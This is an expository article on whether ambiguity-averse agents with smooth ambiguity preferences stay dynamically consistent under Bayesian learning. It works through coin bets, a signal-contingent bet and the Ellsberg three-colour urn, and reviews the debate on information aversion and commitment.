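# Dynamic consistency of ambiguity-averse preferences under Bayesian learning

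## Ambiguity, certainty equivalents and plans made in advance

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan she judged best in advance is still the one she judges best when the time comes to act on it. In the standard theory of choice, this property holds without extra assumptions. It often fails for an agent who does not know which probability model of the world is right and dislikes not knowing, even if she learns from evidence by Bayes' rule and makes no calculation errors. After seeing evidence that her plan provided for, she may prefer to do something else. Economists have known about the problem since at least the early 1990s and have proposed several repairs, first in decision theory and later in the mathematics of investment, but each requires giving something up.

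### Two coins

Suppose an agent can bet on either of two coins, and the bet pays €100 for heads and nothing for tails. She has seen the first coin tossed thousands of times, and it landed heads half the time. The second comes from a workshop that makes two kinds of trick coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. She thinks the second coin is equally likely to be either kind.

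Her overall chance of winning is one half with either coin. With the first she faces only risk, which is uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities she knows. With the second she also faces ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for an investor who can measure how much a stock's price fluctuates but not its average return.

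Each candidate value of the unknown quantity is a model, written θ; here θ is 0.8 or 0.2. The agent's probabilities for the models form her prior, μ. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, describe this as the statistical reading of the theory, in which μ is a prior over the true law governing events and ambiguity is uncertainty about which law that is. This reading is now the usual one.

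### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

An expected-utility agent attaches a utility u(x) to every amount of money x and ranks prospects by their average, or expected, utility. If u(x) = √x, each extra euro adds less utility than the one before, and the bet on the first coin has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The certainty equivalent of a prospect is the sure amount that the agent finds equally good. Here it is €25, since √25 = 5. This is less than the bet's average payoff of €50 because the agent is risk-averse.

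For the second coin, she first calculates her expected utility under each model, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the coin favours heads and 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it favours tails. Averaging these over the prior gives 5 again, so the second bet is also worth €25 to her. Under expected utility, she is therefore indifferent between the coins.

### The smooth ambiguity formula

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, made room for one by bending the expected utilities before averaging them. Their agent ranks prospects by

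V = Σ_θ μ(θ) φ(V_θ),

where V_θ is the expected utility of the whole plan under model θ and φ is an increasing function. The same ranking comes out of a formula in money. Introduce a second utility function v, which applies to uncertainty about models as u applies to risk, and let E_θ u stand for the expected utility V_θ. The value of a prospect is then

v⁻¹( Σ_θ μ(θ) v( u⁻¹( E_θ u ) ) ).

The agent computes a nested certainty equivalent, first using u to find the certainty equivalent within each model and then using v to find the certainty equivalent of those amounts across models. The two versions agree because φ(y) = v(u⁻¹(y)).

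Let v be the natural logarithm. For the second coin, the certainty equivalents within the two models are 8² = €64 and 2² = €4. The average of their logarithms is ½ ln 64 + ½ ln 4 = ln 16, so the nested certainty equivalent is €16. The first coin has only one model, so its certainty equivalent is still €25. Ambiguity therefore lowers the certainty equivalent by €9, although the agent's chance of winning is the same with both coins.

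φ measures how much more she dislikes uncertainty about the model than uncertainty about the toss. In the April 2003 draft of their paper, Klibanoff and colleagues prove that φ is concave exactly when v is a concave transformation of u, which means that the agent is more averse to not knowing the right model than to a lottery with stated odds. If φ is linear, the two attitudes are the same and she maximizes expected utility. They imagine someone whose best guess is that a certain expert has a 20% chance of being right. She regards that figure as softer information than a 20% chance in an objective lottery and wants to act more cautiously.

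The degree of concavity, −φ″/φ′, can change with the level of utility, so adding the same prize to two bets can reverse an agent's choice between them. The same draft gives the example of an agent with φ(y) = ln y who compares two bets, each paying one unit of utility. Bet A wins with probability 0.18 under both of her models. Bet B wins with probability 0.1 under one and 0.3 under the other, and the models are equally likely. She prefers A. Now add to both bets a prize of 100 on a separate event that has probability one half under either model. The expected utilities rise to 50.18 for A and to 50.1 or 50.3 for B. The logarithm is nearly straight over this range, so she prefers B. Apart from the linear case, only φ(x) = −exp(−γx), with γ positive for an ambiguity-averse agent, rules out such reversals, because adding a sure amount k to every expected utility multiplies every term by the same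 exp(−γk). This property is called constant absolute ambiguity aversion.

Maxmin expected utility, due to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), is an older and more severe model of the same dislike. The agent has a set of priors over outcomes rather than a prior over models. She computes the expected utility of a prospect under each prior and keeps the lowest. If her set contains every chance of heads from 0.2 to 0.8, the second coin is worth 2 units of utility, or €4. The smooth formula approaches this figure as ambiguity aversion grows. With the exponential φ, the bet is worth about €20.76 at γ = 0.1, €7.24 at γ = 1 and €4.28 at γ = 10. Klibanoff and colleagues object that a maxmin agent's set may be wider either because her information is poorer or because she dislikes poor information more. The smooth model represents the information with μ and the dislike with φ.

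### Learning which model is right

Let the agent toss the second coin once before she bets. Write h for the history, meaning everything observed so far, and P_θ(h) for its probability under model θ. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior over models:

μ(θ | h) = μ(θ) P_θ(h) / Σ_θ′ μ(θ′) P_θ′(h).

After one toss lands heads, the posterior probability of the heads-favouring model is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The chance that the next toss lands heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An agent with a set of priors can apply Bayes' rule to each one. In *The Price of Relearning* (2026), which uses the same signal probabilities, prior probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 become posteriors between roughly 0.63 and 0.90.

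The most direct way to value the rest of a plan after history h is to replace the prior with the posterior and keep φ fixed, since evidence changes beliefs but not tastes. The new value is Σ_θ μ(θ | h) φ(V_θ(h)), where V_θ(h) is the expected utility of the rest of the plan under θ. The agent's preferences are dynamically consistent if the ranking based on these new values agrees with the original one.

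### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

The trick coin will serve again, with payoffs now in units of utility. If the first toss lands tails, the agent gets nothing. If it lands heads, she may either bet on the second toss, for 10 if it lands heads and 0 otherwise, or pass and take a sure 6. In one version of the problem she must choose before the first toss:

```
choose now --+-- bet  --- first toss --+-- heads: 10 or 0, by second toss
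             |                         +-- tails: 0
             +-- pass --- first toss --+-- heads: 6


+-- tails: 0
```

In the other she waits for the toss:

```
first toss --+-- heads --- choose --+-- bet:  10 or 0, by second toss
             |                      +-- pass: 6
             +-- tails: 0
```

Dynamic consistency requires the same choice in both trees. Her decision matters only if the first toss lands heads, so it should make no difference whether she takes it before or after learning that it has. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, define the property this way and require her preferences before and after to agree on every comparison, including ties. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, require only that the plan she chose remain optimal among the available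 plans that would have paid the same had the event not occurred. Both definitions need to limit comparisons to plans that pay the same if the event does not occur. Otherwise, anyone who spreads a fixed budget over bets on several events would wrongly count as inconsistent, because once one event has happened she will always wish she had staked everything on it.

Consequentialism concerns the second tree alone. Replace the payoff after tails, leaving everything else as it was:

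```
first toss --+-- heads --- choose --+-- bet:  10 or 0, by second toss
             |                      +-- pass: 6
             +-- tails: 10
```

By the time the agent chooses, the coin has landed heads and she can no longer receive the 10. Consequentialism requires her to choose as she did when tails paid nothing. More generally, it requires that choices after an event not depend on payoffs in cases that can no longer occur.

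### Why expected utility has both

After heads, an expected-utility agent values betting at 0.68 × 10 = 6.8 and passing at 6, so she bets. Before the toss, she values the plan to bet at 0.5 × 6.8 = 3.4 and the plan to pass at 0.5 × 6 = 3, so she plans to bet. If tails pays 10, both plans gain 5 and she still plans to bet.

The general reason is that an overall average is the average of conditional averages. Under each model, V_θ = Σ_h P_θ(h) V_θ(h), where the sum runs over what the agent might observe at the next step. Average this over the prior. By Bayes' rule μ(θ) P_θ(h) = P(h) μ(θ | h), where P(h) is the overall probability of h, and so

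Σ_θ μ(θ) V_θ = Σ_h P(h) [ Σ_θ μ(θ | h) V_θ(h) ].

The bracket is what the agent will maximise after seeing h. Raising any bracket raises the total, and no bracket contains a payoff from another history, so both properties hold. The argument works only if the averaging over models applies directly to the V_θ(h). A curved φ prevents this, which is why concavity, as Borgonovo and colleagues put it, "breaks dynamic consistency".

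Under expected utility, dynamic consistency also requires Bayesian updating. Suppose that after heads the agent puts the chance of a second heads at 0.55 instead of 0.68. She then values the bet at 5.5 and passes, against her own plan. Any departure from Bayes' rule creates a similar gap between the planned and updated values of some bet, and a sure amount within that gap will lead her to abandon her plan. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) formally proved the link between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating. Consistency requires updating to agree with the agent's own view of the evidence, which may be wrong. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) includes a theorem that every dynamically consistent expected-utility agent updates as a Bayesian on some subjective account of how signals arise, whatever the true account is.

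The underlying axiom is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it in *The sure-thing principle*, an extract from his 1954 book, with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes the next presidential election will affect its value. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing. Formally, if two prospects have the same payoff on some event, their ranking does not depend on what that payoff is.

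*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) gives a short derivation of the sure-thing principle from dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency requires the ranking of two plans in advance to match the ranking of the two actions after the event. Consequentialism requires that the later ranking not depend on payoffs outside the event, so the ranking in advance cannot depend on them either. The argument also assumes that the agent judges a plan only by what it pays in each case. An agent who violates the sure-thing principle, as the one with the logarithmic φ did when both her bets gained the same prize, must therefore violate at least one of the two properties in some decision tree.

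### What is at stake in practice

Together the two properties allow an agent to solve a long problem backwards from its last date. The agent settles the final choices first, treats their values as payoffs, then moves back one date and repeats. Savochkin and colleagues stress that the resulting choices are also optimal from the standpoint of the first date. With ten dates, two possible signals between one date and the next, and two actions at each date, there are 1,023 decision points. Working backwards takes 1,023 comparisons, while the number of complete plans is 2 to the power 1,023. Most applied models of investment and saving depend on this method.

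Dynamic consistency also keeps free information from having a negative value. Suppose the agent may either bet on the second toss or take the sure 6, whatever the first toss shows. If she cannot see the first toss, the bet is worth 5 and she takes the 6. If she can see it, she bets after heads, which is worth 6.8, and takes the 6 after tails, for an average of 6.4. An expected-utility agent never loses by looking, because she can always ignore what she sees. An inconsistent agent can lose, because after seeing the toss she may not follow the plan she preferred beforehand. Savochkin and colleagues note that weaker forms of consistency, such as Hanany and Klibanoff's, can also keep the value of information from being negative. Siniscalchi observes that, without such protection, an agent who foresees her own change of mind may turn down free information if doing so also limits what she can do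 later.

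## A bet placed after a signal: how the plan reverses

An ambiguity-averse agent can abandon her own plan even in an example with only two models, one signal and one choice. The models are G (good) and B (bad), and she gives each a prior probability of ½. She will see one of two signals, and the favourable one, g, has probability 0.8 under G and 0.2 under B, as heads had for the two kinds of trick coin. If she sees g, she chooses the size L of a bet that leaves her with 100 + 30L euros under G and 100 − 80L euros under B. L may not exceed 5/4, the size at which she would lose everything under B. If she sees the other signal, she cannot bet and has €100.

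Her utility is linear, u(x) = x, and φ is the natural logarithm, so all her caution comes from ambiguity rather than risk. If the bet's outcome is still random once the model is fixed, 100 + 30L and 100 − 80L are its average payoffs, and only the averages matter with linear utility.

### The plan and the later choice

Before the signal, the agent values the whole plan under each model:

V_G = 0.8 (100 + 30L) + 0.2 × 100 = 100 + 24L
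V_B = 0.2 (100 − 80L) + 0.8 × 100 = 100 − 16L

She chooses L to maximise ½ ln(100 + 24L) + ½ ln(100 − 16L). Setting the derivative to zero gives 24/(100 + 24L) = 16/(100 − 16L), so L = 800/768 = 25/24. At that size the plan is worth €125 under G and €83.33 under B. Its certainty equivalent is the square root of 125 × 83.33, or €102.06. Without the bet she would have €100, so the chance to bet is worth about €2 to her.

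Now g arrives. By Bayes' rule the posterior probability of G is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and she maximises 0.8 ln(100 + 30L) + 0.2 ln(100 − 80L). The condition for the best L is 24/(100 + 30L) = 16/(100 − 80L), which gives L = 800/2400 = 1/3. She bets less than a third of what she had planned, although g is the signal she was waiting for and has raised her confidence in G from 0.5 to 0.8.

An ambiguity-neutral agent with the same beliefs values the plan at 100 + 4L in advance and at 100 + 8L after g, so she wants the largest possible bet at both dates. The table shows each agent's certainty equivalent, in euros, for four sizes of bet.

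| Bet size L | Ambiguity-averse, in advance | Ambiguity-averse, after g | Ambiguity-neutral, in advance | Ambiguity-neutral, after g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1/3 | 101.11 | 101.43 | 101.33 | 102.67 |
| 25/24 | 102.06 | 86.87 | 104.17 | 108.33 |
| 5/4 | 101.98 | 0 | 105.00 | 110.00 |

After g, the ambiguity-averse agent prefers a smaller bet, and would even rather not bet at all than carry out her plan, which she now values at €86.87. The 0 in the last row arises because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth under B approaches zero.

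By the standard she applied at the first date, changing her mind costs her 95 cents, the difference between 102.06 and 101.11. If she foresees the change, she would pay to prevent it. Suppose the signal is already in a sealed envelope, and she can order her bet before or after opening it. The same bets are available either way, and the order counts only if the envelope holds g. She would give up as much as 93 cents of her €100 to order first. The ambiguity-neutral agent would pay nothing, since she orders the same bet in either case. Savochkin and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a different example, where an agent who knows how she will choose later is willing to pay a small amount to stay uninformed.

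### Why the two dates give the models different weights

Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, trace the reversal by asking what a small change in the plan is worth to the agent at each date. Take any choice she will make after a history h, and suppose that raising it slightly changes V_θ(h), the expected utility of the rest of the plan under model θ, by an amount d_θ. In the bet, each extra unit of L gives d_G = 30 and d_B = −80. Since the change matters only if h occurs, it alters the expected utility of the whole plan by P_θ(h) d_θ. By the chain rule, the value of the plan at the first date changes by

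Σ_θ μ(θ) P_θ(h) φ′(V_θ) d_θ.

After h, the agent looks only at what remains. Its value changes by Σ_θ μ(θ | h) φ′(V_θ(h)) d_θ. Bayes' rule makes μ(θ | h) equal to μ(θ) P_θ(h) divided by P(h), which is the same number for every model, so this has the same sign as

Σ_θ μ(θ) P_θ(h) φ′(V_θ(h)) d_θ.

The two sums contain the same prior, likelihoods and d_θ, and differ only in where the agent evaluates φ′. The planner evaluates it at the expected utility of the whole plan, including what she would get after signals that never came. The later self, who is the same agent once she has seen h, evaluates it at the expected utility of what remains of the plan. If the ratio φ′(V_θ)/φ′(V_θ(h)) is the same for every model, one sum is a fixed multiple of the other, so the two selves agree about every small change. If the ratio differs between two models, the planner would welcome some small change that the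 later self would refuse.

At the planned bet of 25/24, the whole plan is worth 125 under G and 83.33 under B. What remains after g is worth 131.25 under G and 16.67 under B. Since the derivative of ln x is 1/x, the ratio is 131.25/125 = 1.05 under G but only 16.67/83.33 = 0.2 under B. Scaled to add up to one, the planner's weights on G and B are 0.73 and 0.27, while the later self's are 0.34 and 0.66. For the later self, another unit of L therefore has a weighted gain of about 10 and a weighted loss of about 53.

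At L = 0 the agent has €100 under either model and after either signal, so φ′ is the same everywhere, and the planner and the later self both put weights of 0.8 on G and 0.2 on B. Raising the bet is worthwhile as long as the weight on G exceeds 8/11, or about 0.73, because 30 × 8/11 equals 80 × 3/11. Both selves therefore prefer some bet to none. As L grows, the agent does increasingly worse under B than under G, and a concave φ shifts weight towards B. After g, each unit of L widens the gap between the expected payoffs under G and B by €110. Over the whole plan it widens the gap by only €40, because the bet takes place in 80% of cases under G and 20% under B. The later self's weight on G therefore falls faster, reaching 8/11 at L = 1/3, while the planner's reaches it at L = 25/24.

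Hanany and Klibanoff note that their condition reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating when φ is linear or when the chosen plan pays a constant amount. The agreement at L = 0 is an example of the second case.

The reversal also occurs when φ is exponential instead of logarithmic. The logarithm makes the agent more averse to ambiguity when she is poorer, and after g she can be much poorer. The exponential φ(x) = −exp(−γx) removes that effect because its absolute ambiguity aversion is constant. The planner now stops raising L when exp(40γL) = 1.5, and the later self stops when exp(110γL) = 1.5. The planned bet is therefore 110/40 = 2.75 times the later one for any γ, as long as neither reaches the limit of 5/4. With γ = 0.01, which matches the logarithm's curvature at €100, the agent plans a bet of 1.01 and places one of 0.37. She wants the largest bet at both dates, as an ambiguity-neutral agent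 would, only if γ is below about 0.003.

### The reversal as a Jensen gap

The same fact has a second form, which concerns the values of whole plans instead of small changes to them. Take the value that the later self will assign after each signal, and average these values over the signals. By Bayes' rule, the result is

Σ_h P(h) Σ_θ μ(θ | h) φ(V_θ(h)) = Σ_θ μ(θ) Σ_h P_θ(h) φ(V_θ(h)).

At the first date, however, the agent maximises Σ_θ μ(θ) φ(V_θ), where V_θ is itself the average Σ_h P_θ(h) V_θ(h). The difference between the two is

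J = Σ_θ μ(θ) [ φ( Σ_h P_θ(h) V_θ(h) ) − Σ_h P_θ(h) φ( V_θ(h) ) ].

By Jensen's inequality, a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function's values, so every bracket is zero or positive. J is called a Jensen gap, and it is zero for every plan if φ is linear.

The value of a plan at the first date is the average of the later values plus J. Each later self maximises her own part of the average and ignores J. If J does not depend on their choices, they follow the plan. But in the bet, J depends strongly on L. Values here are in logarithms, relative to having €100 for sure. At L = 1/3, the later values average 0.007 and J is 0.004, for a total of 0.011. At L = 25/24, the later values average −0.070 and J is 0.091, for a total of 0.020. Moving from the small bet to the large one lowers the average of the later values by 0.078 and raises J by 0.087.

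The gap arises because the agent treats the signal differently at the two dates. Before she sees it, which signal will arrive is a risk with known probabilities within each model, and her linear utility makes her indifferent to that risk. Under B, for example, she has a 20% chance of ending with €16.67 and an 80% chance of ending with €100, which she averages to €83.33 before applying φ. After g, she applies φ to the €16.67 itself.

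In *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection for Smooth Ambiguity Preferences*, Guan, Liang and Xia (2023) explain that when φ is nonlinear, the expectation within each model and the expectation across models do not reduce to a single expectation. This makes the agent sensitive to ambiguity, and it also makes a strategy that is optimal today suboptimal tomorrow. Making φ linear would therefore remove the inconsistency, but it would also remove the ambiguity aversion.

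In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) also test for dynamic consistency by comparing two valuations. Their equation links the certainty equivalent of a plan judged all at once to the certainty equivalents that the agent computes period by period. They prove that preferences that allow both valuations, and always rank a plan higher when its payoff is better in every case, must have a constant attitude to ambiguity. The exponential version of the bet shows that a constant attitude is not sufficient.

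### A signal with no information in it

We can check whether learning causes the reversal by replacing the signal g, which is evidence about the models, with the toss of a fair coin that has nothing to do with G or B. If the coin lands heads, the agent may place a bet that adds 60L under G and takes away 40L under B. If it lands tails, she has her €100 as before.

Before the toss, V_G = 100 + 30L and V_B = 100 − 20L, and the condition 30/(100 + 30L) = 20/(100 − 20L) gives L = 5/6. After heads, the posterior is ½ for each model, the same as the prior, but the condition becomes 60/(100 + 60L) = 40/(100 − 40L), which gives L = 5/12, half the planned bet. If she kept to the plan, she would end with €150 or €66.67. The square root of their product is €100, so the planned bet is now worth exactly as much to her as not betting.

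Bayes' rule changes no probability here, so the reversal must have another cause. Before the toss, the best plan is worth €125 under G and €83.33 under B, a difference of €41.67. After heads, a bet of 5/12 has the same two values. The agent wants this difference between the models at both dates. Before the toss, she needs a bet of 5/6 to get it, because the bet has only an even chance of taking place. After heads, the bet is certain to take place, so half that bet is enough. An ambiguity-neutral agent does not care about the difference and wants the largest bet at both dates.

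*The Price of Relearning* makes a similar point about organisations that update every probability correctly but still change the criterion by which they judge an earlier plan. They change it because they build a new set of priors around each new estimate. In the bets here, the agent keeps her original prior, φ and utility function, but applies φ to a different quantity.

### Could the agent keep Bayes' rule and change φ?

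If the later self is too cautious, perhaps she should become less averse to ambiguity once the signal arrives. With the exponential φ and the fair coin, setting γ to exactly half its original value after heads makes her choose the planned bet.

It does not work in general, and a small change to the original bet shows why. Suppose that after the unfavourable signal the agent receives €200 under G and €50 under B, instead of €100 under both. The bet after g has the same terms as before. Now V_G = 120 + 24L and V_B = 60 − 16L. Evaluated before the signal, the first unit of L changes her value by ½ (24/120 − 16/60), which is negative, so she plans not to bet. She is already much better off under G than under B, and the bet would widen the difference.

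After g she can no longer receive the €200 or the €50. If she does not bet, she has €100 under both models, so any differentiable φ has the same slope at both. Her weights are then the Bayesian 0.8 and 0.2, and a small bet gains 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 80 = 8 per unit. She therefore bets, whatever differentiable φ she has by then. With the logarithm she again chooses 1/3. This time the later self is bolder than the planner, so ambiguity aversion does not always make the later choice more cautious than the plan.

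Hanany and Klibanoff state the general result that no dynamically consistent rule for smooth ambiguity preferences updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, even if the agent may revise φ freely after the evidence. They restore consistency by keeping φ and reweighting the posterior according to the plan she chose. The posterior of 0.8 is still the correct probability of G given g, and an ambiguity-neutral agent who uses it carries out her plan. But when φ is curved, correct probabilities and a fixed φ are not enough to reproduce the planner's weights, because those weights also depend on payoffs in cases that did not occur. In *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009) instead have the agent apply φ to one period at a time, which changes the planner's valuation.

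### What happens as evidence accumulates

The agent's earlier and later selves disagree only because she is still unsure which model is right. Suppose she observes several independent signals from the same source before she plans her bet. Each favourable signal multiplies the odds on G by four, and each unfavourable one divides them by four. The table shows the bet she plans to make if the next signal is favourable and the bet she makes after seeing that signal.

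| Odds on G when she plans | Planned bet | Bet after the next favourable signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| 4 to 1 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 16 to 1 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 64 to 1 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Both columns approach 5/4, the bet that an ambiguity-neutral agent would make. If the evidence favours B instead, both columns and the ambiguity-neutral bet fall to zero. φ has not changed, but it affects the bet less and less as the average over models comes to give nearly all its weight to one of them. That average is then nearly φ of a single number, and because φ is increasing, it ranks plans in the same way as the number itself.

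Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves a general version of this for a finite number of possible observations. If the true model generates independent observations and a Bayesian agent updates her prior after each one, the posterior concentrates on the true model, and the smooth-ambiguity value of any prospect tends to φ applied to its expected utility under that model. Convergence is exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on the relative entropy between the models, which measures the average evidence one observation gives for the true model against another. For G against B it is 0.6 × ln 4, or 0.83, when G is true, so the odds on G grow by a factor of about 2.3 per signal on a typical path. After ten signals, eight of them favourable, the odds are 4,096 to 1.

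The theorem requires the true model to lie in the support of the prior, so the agent must give some weight to every neighbourhood of it. If she rules it out from the start, her posterior settles instead on whichever of her models is closest to the truth in relative entropy. In the limit, she then behaves as an expected-utility agent, but with the wrong probabilities. If several of her models are equally close, the posterior may never settle on any one. Hashidate concludes that learning is a substitute for ambiguity aversion.

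That conclusion assumes the agent understands what the evidence means. In the smooth model with Bayesian updating, she may not know which model is true, but she knows exactly how likely each signal is under each of them. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider study an agent who has several priors and receives ambiguous signals, whose quality she is unsure of. For her, ambiguity need not vanish even in the limit. An agent may also stop learning long before the limit. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), the agent chooses when to stop gathering evidence, and the best choice can be to gather none.

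## The three-colour urn with partial information

The reversal also occurs in the best-known example of ambiguity, an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the agent does not know. She bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn. Her first choice is between betting on red and betting on black, and her second is between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". With a prize of $100, the four bets pay as follows.

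| Bet | If red | If black | If yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people choose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Each time they take the bet with the known chance of winning (1/3 and 2/3, respectively). No single probability of black can explain both choices, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. The second pair adds $100 on yellow to both bets in the first, so the usual choices violate the sure-thing principle.

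In the dynamic version, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before she bets on red or black. The usual choices then cannot satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. If a yellow ball pays $100 whichever colour she picks, she prefers black in advance, so dynamic consistency requires her to bet on black after learning that the ball is not yellow. If a yellow ball pays nothing, she prefers red in advance, so dynamic consistency requires her to bet on red after learning the same thing. But once she knows the ball is not yellow, the two situations offer the same bets on the same urn, so consequentialism requires the same choice in both. The conflict does not depend on φ, the prior or how she revises her beliefs.

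### The urn with smooth ambiguity preferences

Savochkin and colleagues work through the case in which a yellow ball pays. Let p be the share of the 60 unknown balls that are black, so that the chances of red, black and yellow are 1/3, 2p/3 and 2(1 − p)/3. Each p between 0 and 1 is a model, and the agent's prior is uniform. Utility is linear and φ(x) = ln(1 + x). In advance, "black or yellow" has an expected payoff of $66.67 under every model, and its value is ln 67.67, or 4.21. "Red or yellow" has the same expected payoff on average, but it ranges from $33.33 if all the unknown balls are black to $100 if they are all yellow. Its value is

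∫₀¹ ln( 1 + 100 [1/3 + 2(1 − p)/3] ) dp ≈ 4.17.

She therefore plans to bet on black if the ball is not yellow.

When she learns that the ball is red or black, the chance of red under model p becomes 1/(1 + 2p) and the chance of black becomes 2p/(1 + 2p). Savochkin and colleagues put these updated chances into the formula and leave the weights on the models unchanged. Black is now worth 3.69 and red 3.98, so she switches to red.

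That rule updates the probabilities within each model but not the weights on the models. The announcement "not yellow" is evidence about which model is right, because its probability was 1/3 if all the unknown balls are yellow and 1 if they are all black. Full Bayesian updating changes the weight on model p from 1 to (1 + 2p)/2, which puts more weight on models with more black balls. Black is then worth 3.84 and red 3.89, so the reversal still occurs. The table gives the certainty equivalents in dollars.

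| Bet on a ball that is not yellow | In advance, with $100 if yellow | After "not yellow", old weights | After "not yellow", Bayesian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 63.77 | 52.36 | 47.94 |
| Black | 66.67 | 39.11 | 45.66 |

The correction matters because the old weights produce a reversal even without ambiguity aversion. If φ is linear, both bets are worth $66.67 before the announcement. After it, the old weights make red worth $54.93 and black $45.07. With the Bayesian weights, each is worth $50, so an ambiguity-neutral agent is indifferent at both dates. Most of the $13.25 gap in the middle column therefore comes from the incomplete update, while the $2.28 gap in the last column comes from ambiguity aversion alone.

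The remaining gap is small because, with the Bayesian weights, red and black have the same average chance of winning and the same variance across models. They differ in their worst cases, since red has a chance of at least 1/3 under every model, while black has none if all the unknown balls are yellow. The logarithm penalises that possibility heavily. Before the announcement, yellow also paid, so extra yellow balls made up for any shortage of black ones, but they no longer do once the ball is known not to be yellow.

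### Paying not to know

Now suppose the agent can choose whether to hear the announcement before she bets. If the ball is yellow, her bet makes no difference. If it is not yellow, she knows she will bet on red. Listening therefore gives her the "red or yellow" bet, which she values at $63.77. If she does not listen, she bets on black and holds "black or yellow", which she values at $66.67.

```
choose now --+-- don't listen --- bet on black ------ worth 66.67
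             |
             +-- listen --+-- yellow: 100
                          +-- not yellow: bet on red   (whole branch worth 63.77)
```

She would pay up to $2.90 to stay uninformed. The information is free and true, and nobody else can use it against her.

An agent who does not foresee her change of mind fares worse. She listens, intending to bet on black, and then pays a dollar to switch to red when she hears that the ball is not yellow. She ends up with "red or yellow" minus a dollar whenever the ball is not yellow, although she could have had "red or yellow" without paying. Naive planning can thus lead to a plan that is never better than another available one and is sometimes worse.

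### Does the urn discredit ambiguity aversion?

*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) opened an exchange in *Economics and Philosophy* about examples like these. It argues that if we accept the usual urn choices as rational, we must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, namely aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that someone who sees the consequences of the usual urn choices should reconsider them.

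In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi argues that the agent who refuses to listen objects to handing the choice to a later self who wants a different bet, not to the information itself. If she can commit to black before she hears the announcement, she holds "black or yellow" whether or not she listens, and the price she will pay to stay uninformed falls from $2.90 to zero. Siniscalchi compares her to a person who prefers an even chance of $10 to a sure $2. That choice does not show a taste for risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff.

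He adds that information can never hurt an agent who can commit, as long as she judges plans by what they pay, and that it can help her. Suppose that without listening she can choose only between "red or yellow" and black alone, which she values at $63.77 and $25.52. If she listens, she can bet separately after each announcement. With commitment she would plan black after "not yellow" and yellow after "yellow", which she values at $66.67, so listening is worth $2.90 to her. Without commitment she will bet on red after "not yellow", which brings the value back to $63.77, so listening is worth nothing to her.

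Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject commitment as a defence. They argue that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes is protecting himself from a physical urge, whereas an ambiguity-averse agent is protecting herself from a way of thinking that she chose and can change if she finds it unsatisfactory. Siniscalchi replies that theorists should study preferences only after the agent has had time to reconsider them. If she still wants black now and red later, he argues, calling her inconsistent expresses the critic's own taste.

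Neither argument settles the urn case. The later self prefers red because she has lost the hedge that made black attractive, not because of an urge, and both selves can explain their choices. But this explanation will satisfy only someone who already accepts that a payoff on yellow may affect a choice between red and black. The sure-thing principle, which the critics defend, denies this. The example does establish that a person who makes the usual choices and finds both dynamic consistency and consequentialism compelling has to revise something, but it doesn't show what she should revise.

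Critics raise the complaint about unrecoverable costs against agents who keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. In their example, the agent can pay a fee before the draw to improve her payoff if the ball is yellow. Suppose the fee raises that payoff from nothing to $10, and if the ball is not yellow, she chooses between a bet that pays $10 on red and one that pays $10 on black. Take a maxmin agent whose priors allow any number of black balls. If the fee is $3, paying it and betting on black gives her an expected $3.67 under every prior, while not paying and betting on red gives $3.33, so she pays and plans to bet on black. If the fee is $4, she does not pay and plans to bet on red.

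Now suppose the ball is not yellow. In both cases she faces the same urn and the same two bets, and the fee is either gone or was never paid. If she is dynamically consistent, she bets on black in the first case and on red in the second. Siniscalchi points out that giving up consequentialism means letting choices depend on the past in this way, so the dependence is not a contradiction. But he shares some of the critics' unease. His own objection is that the same agent, given the same information in two different decision trees, may perceive different amounts of ambiguity.

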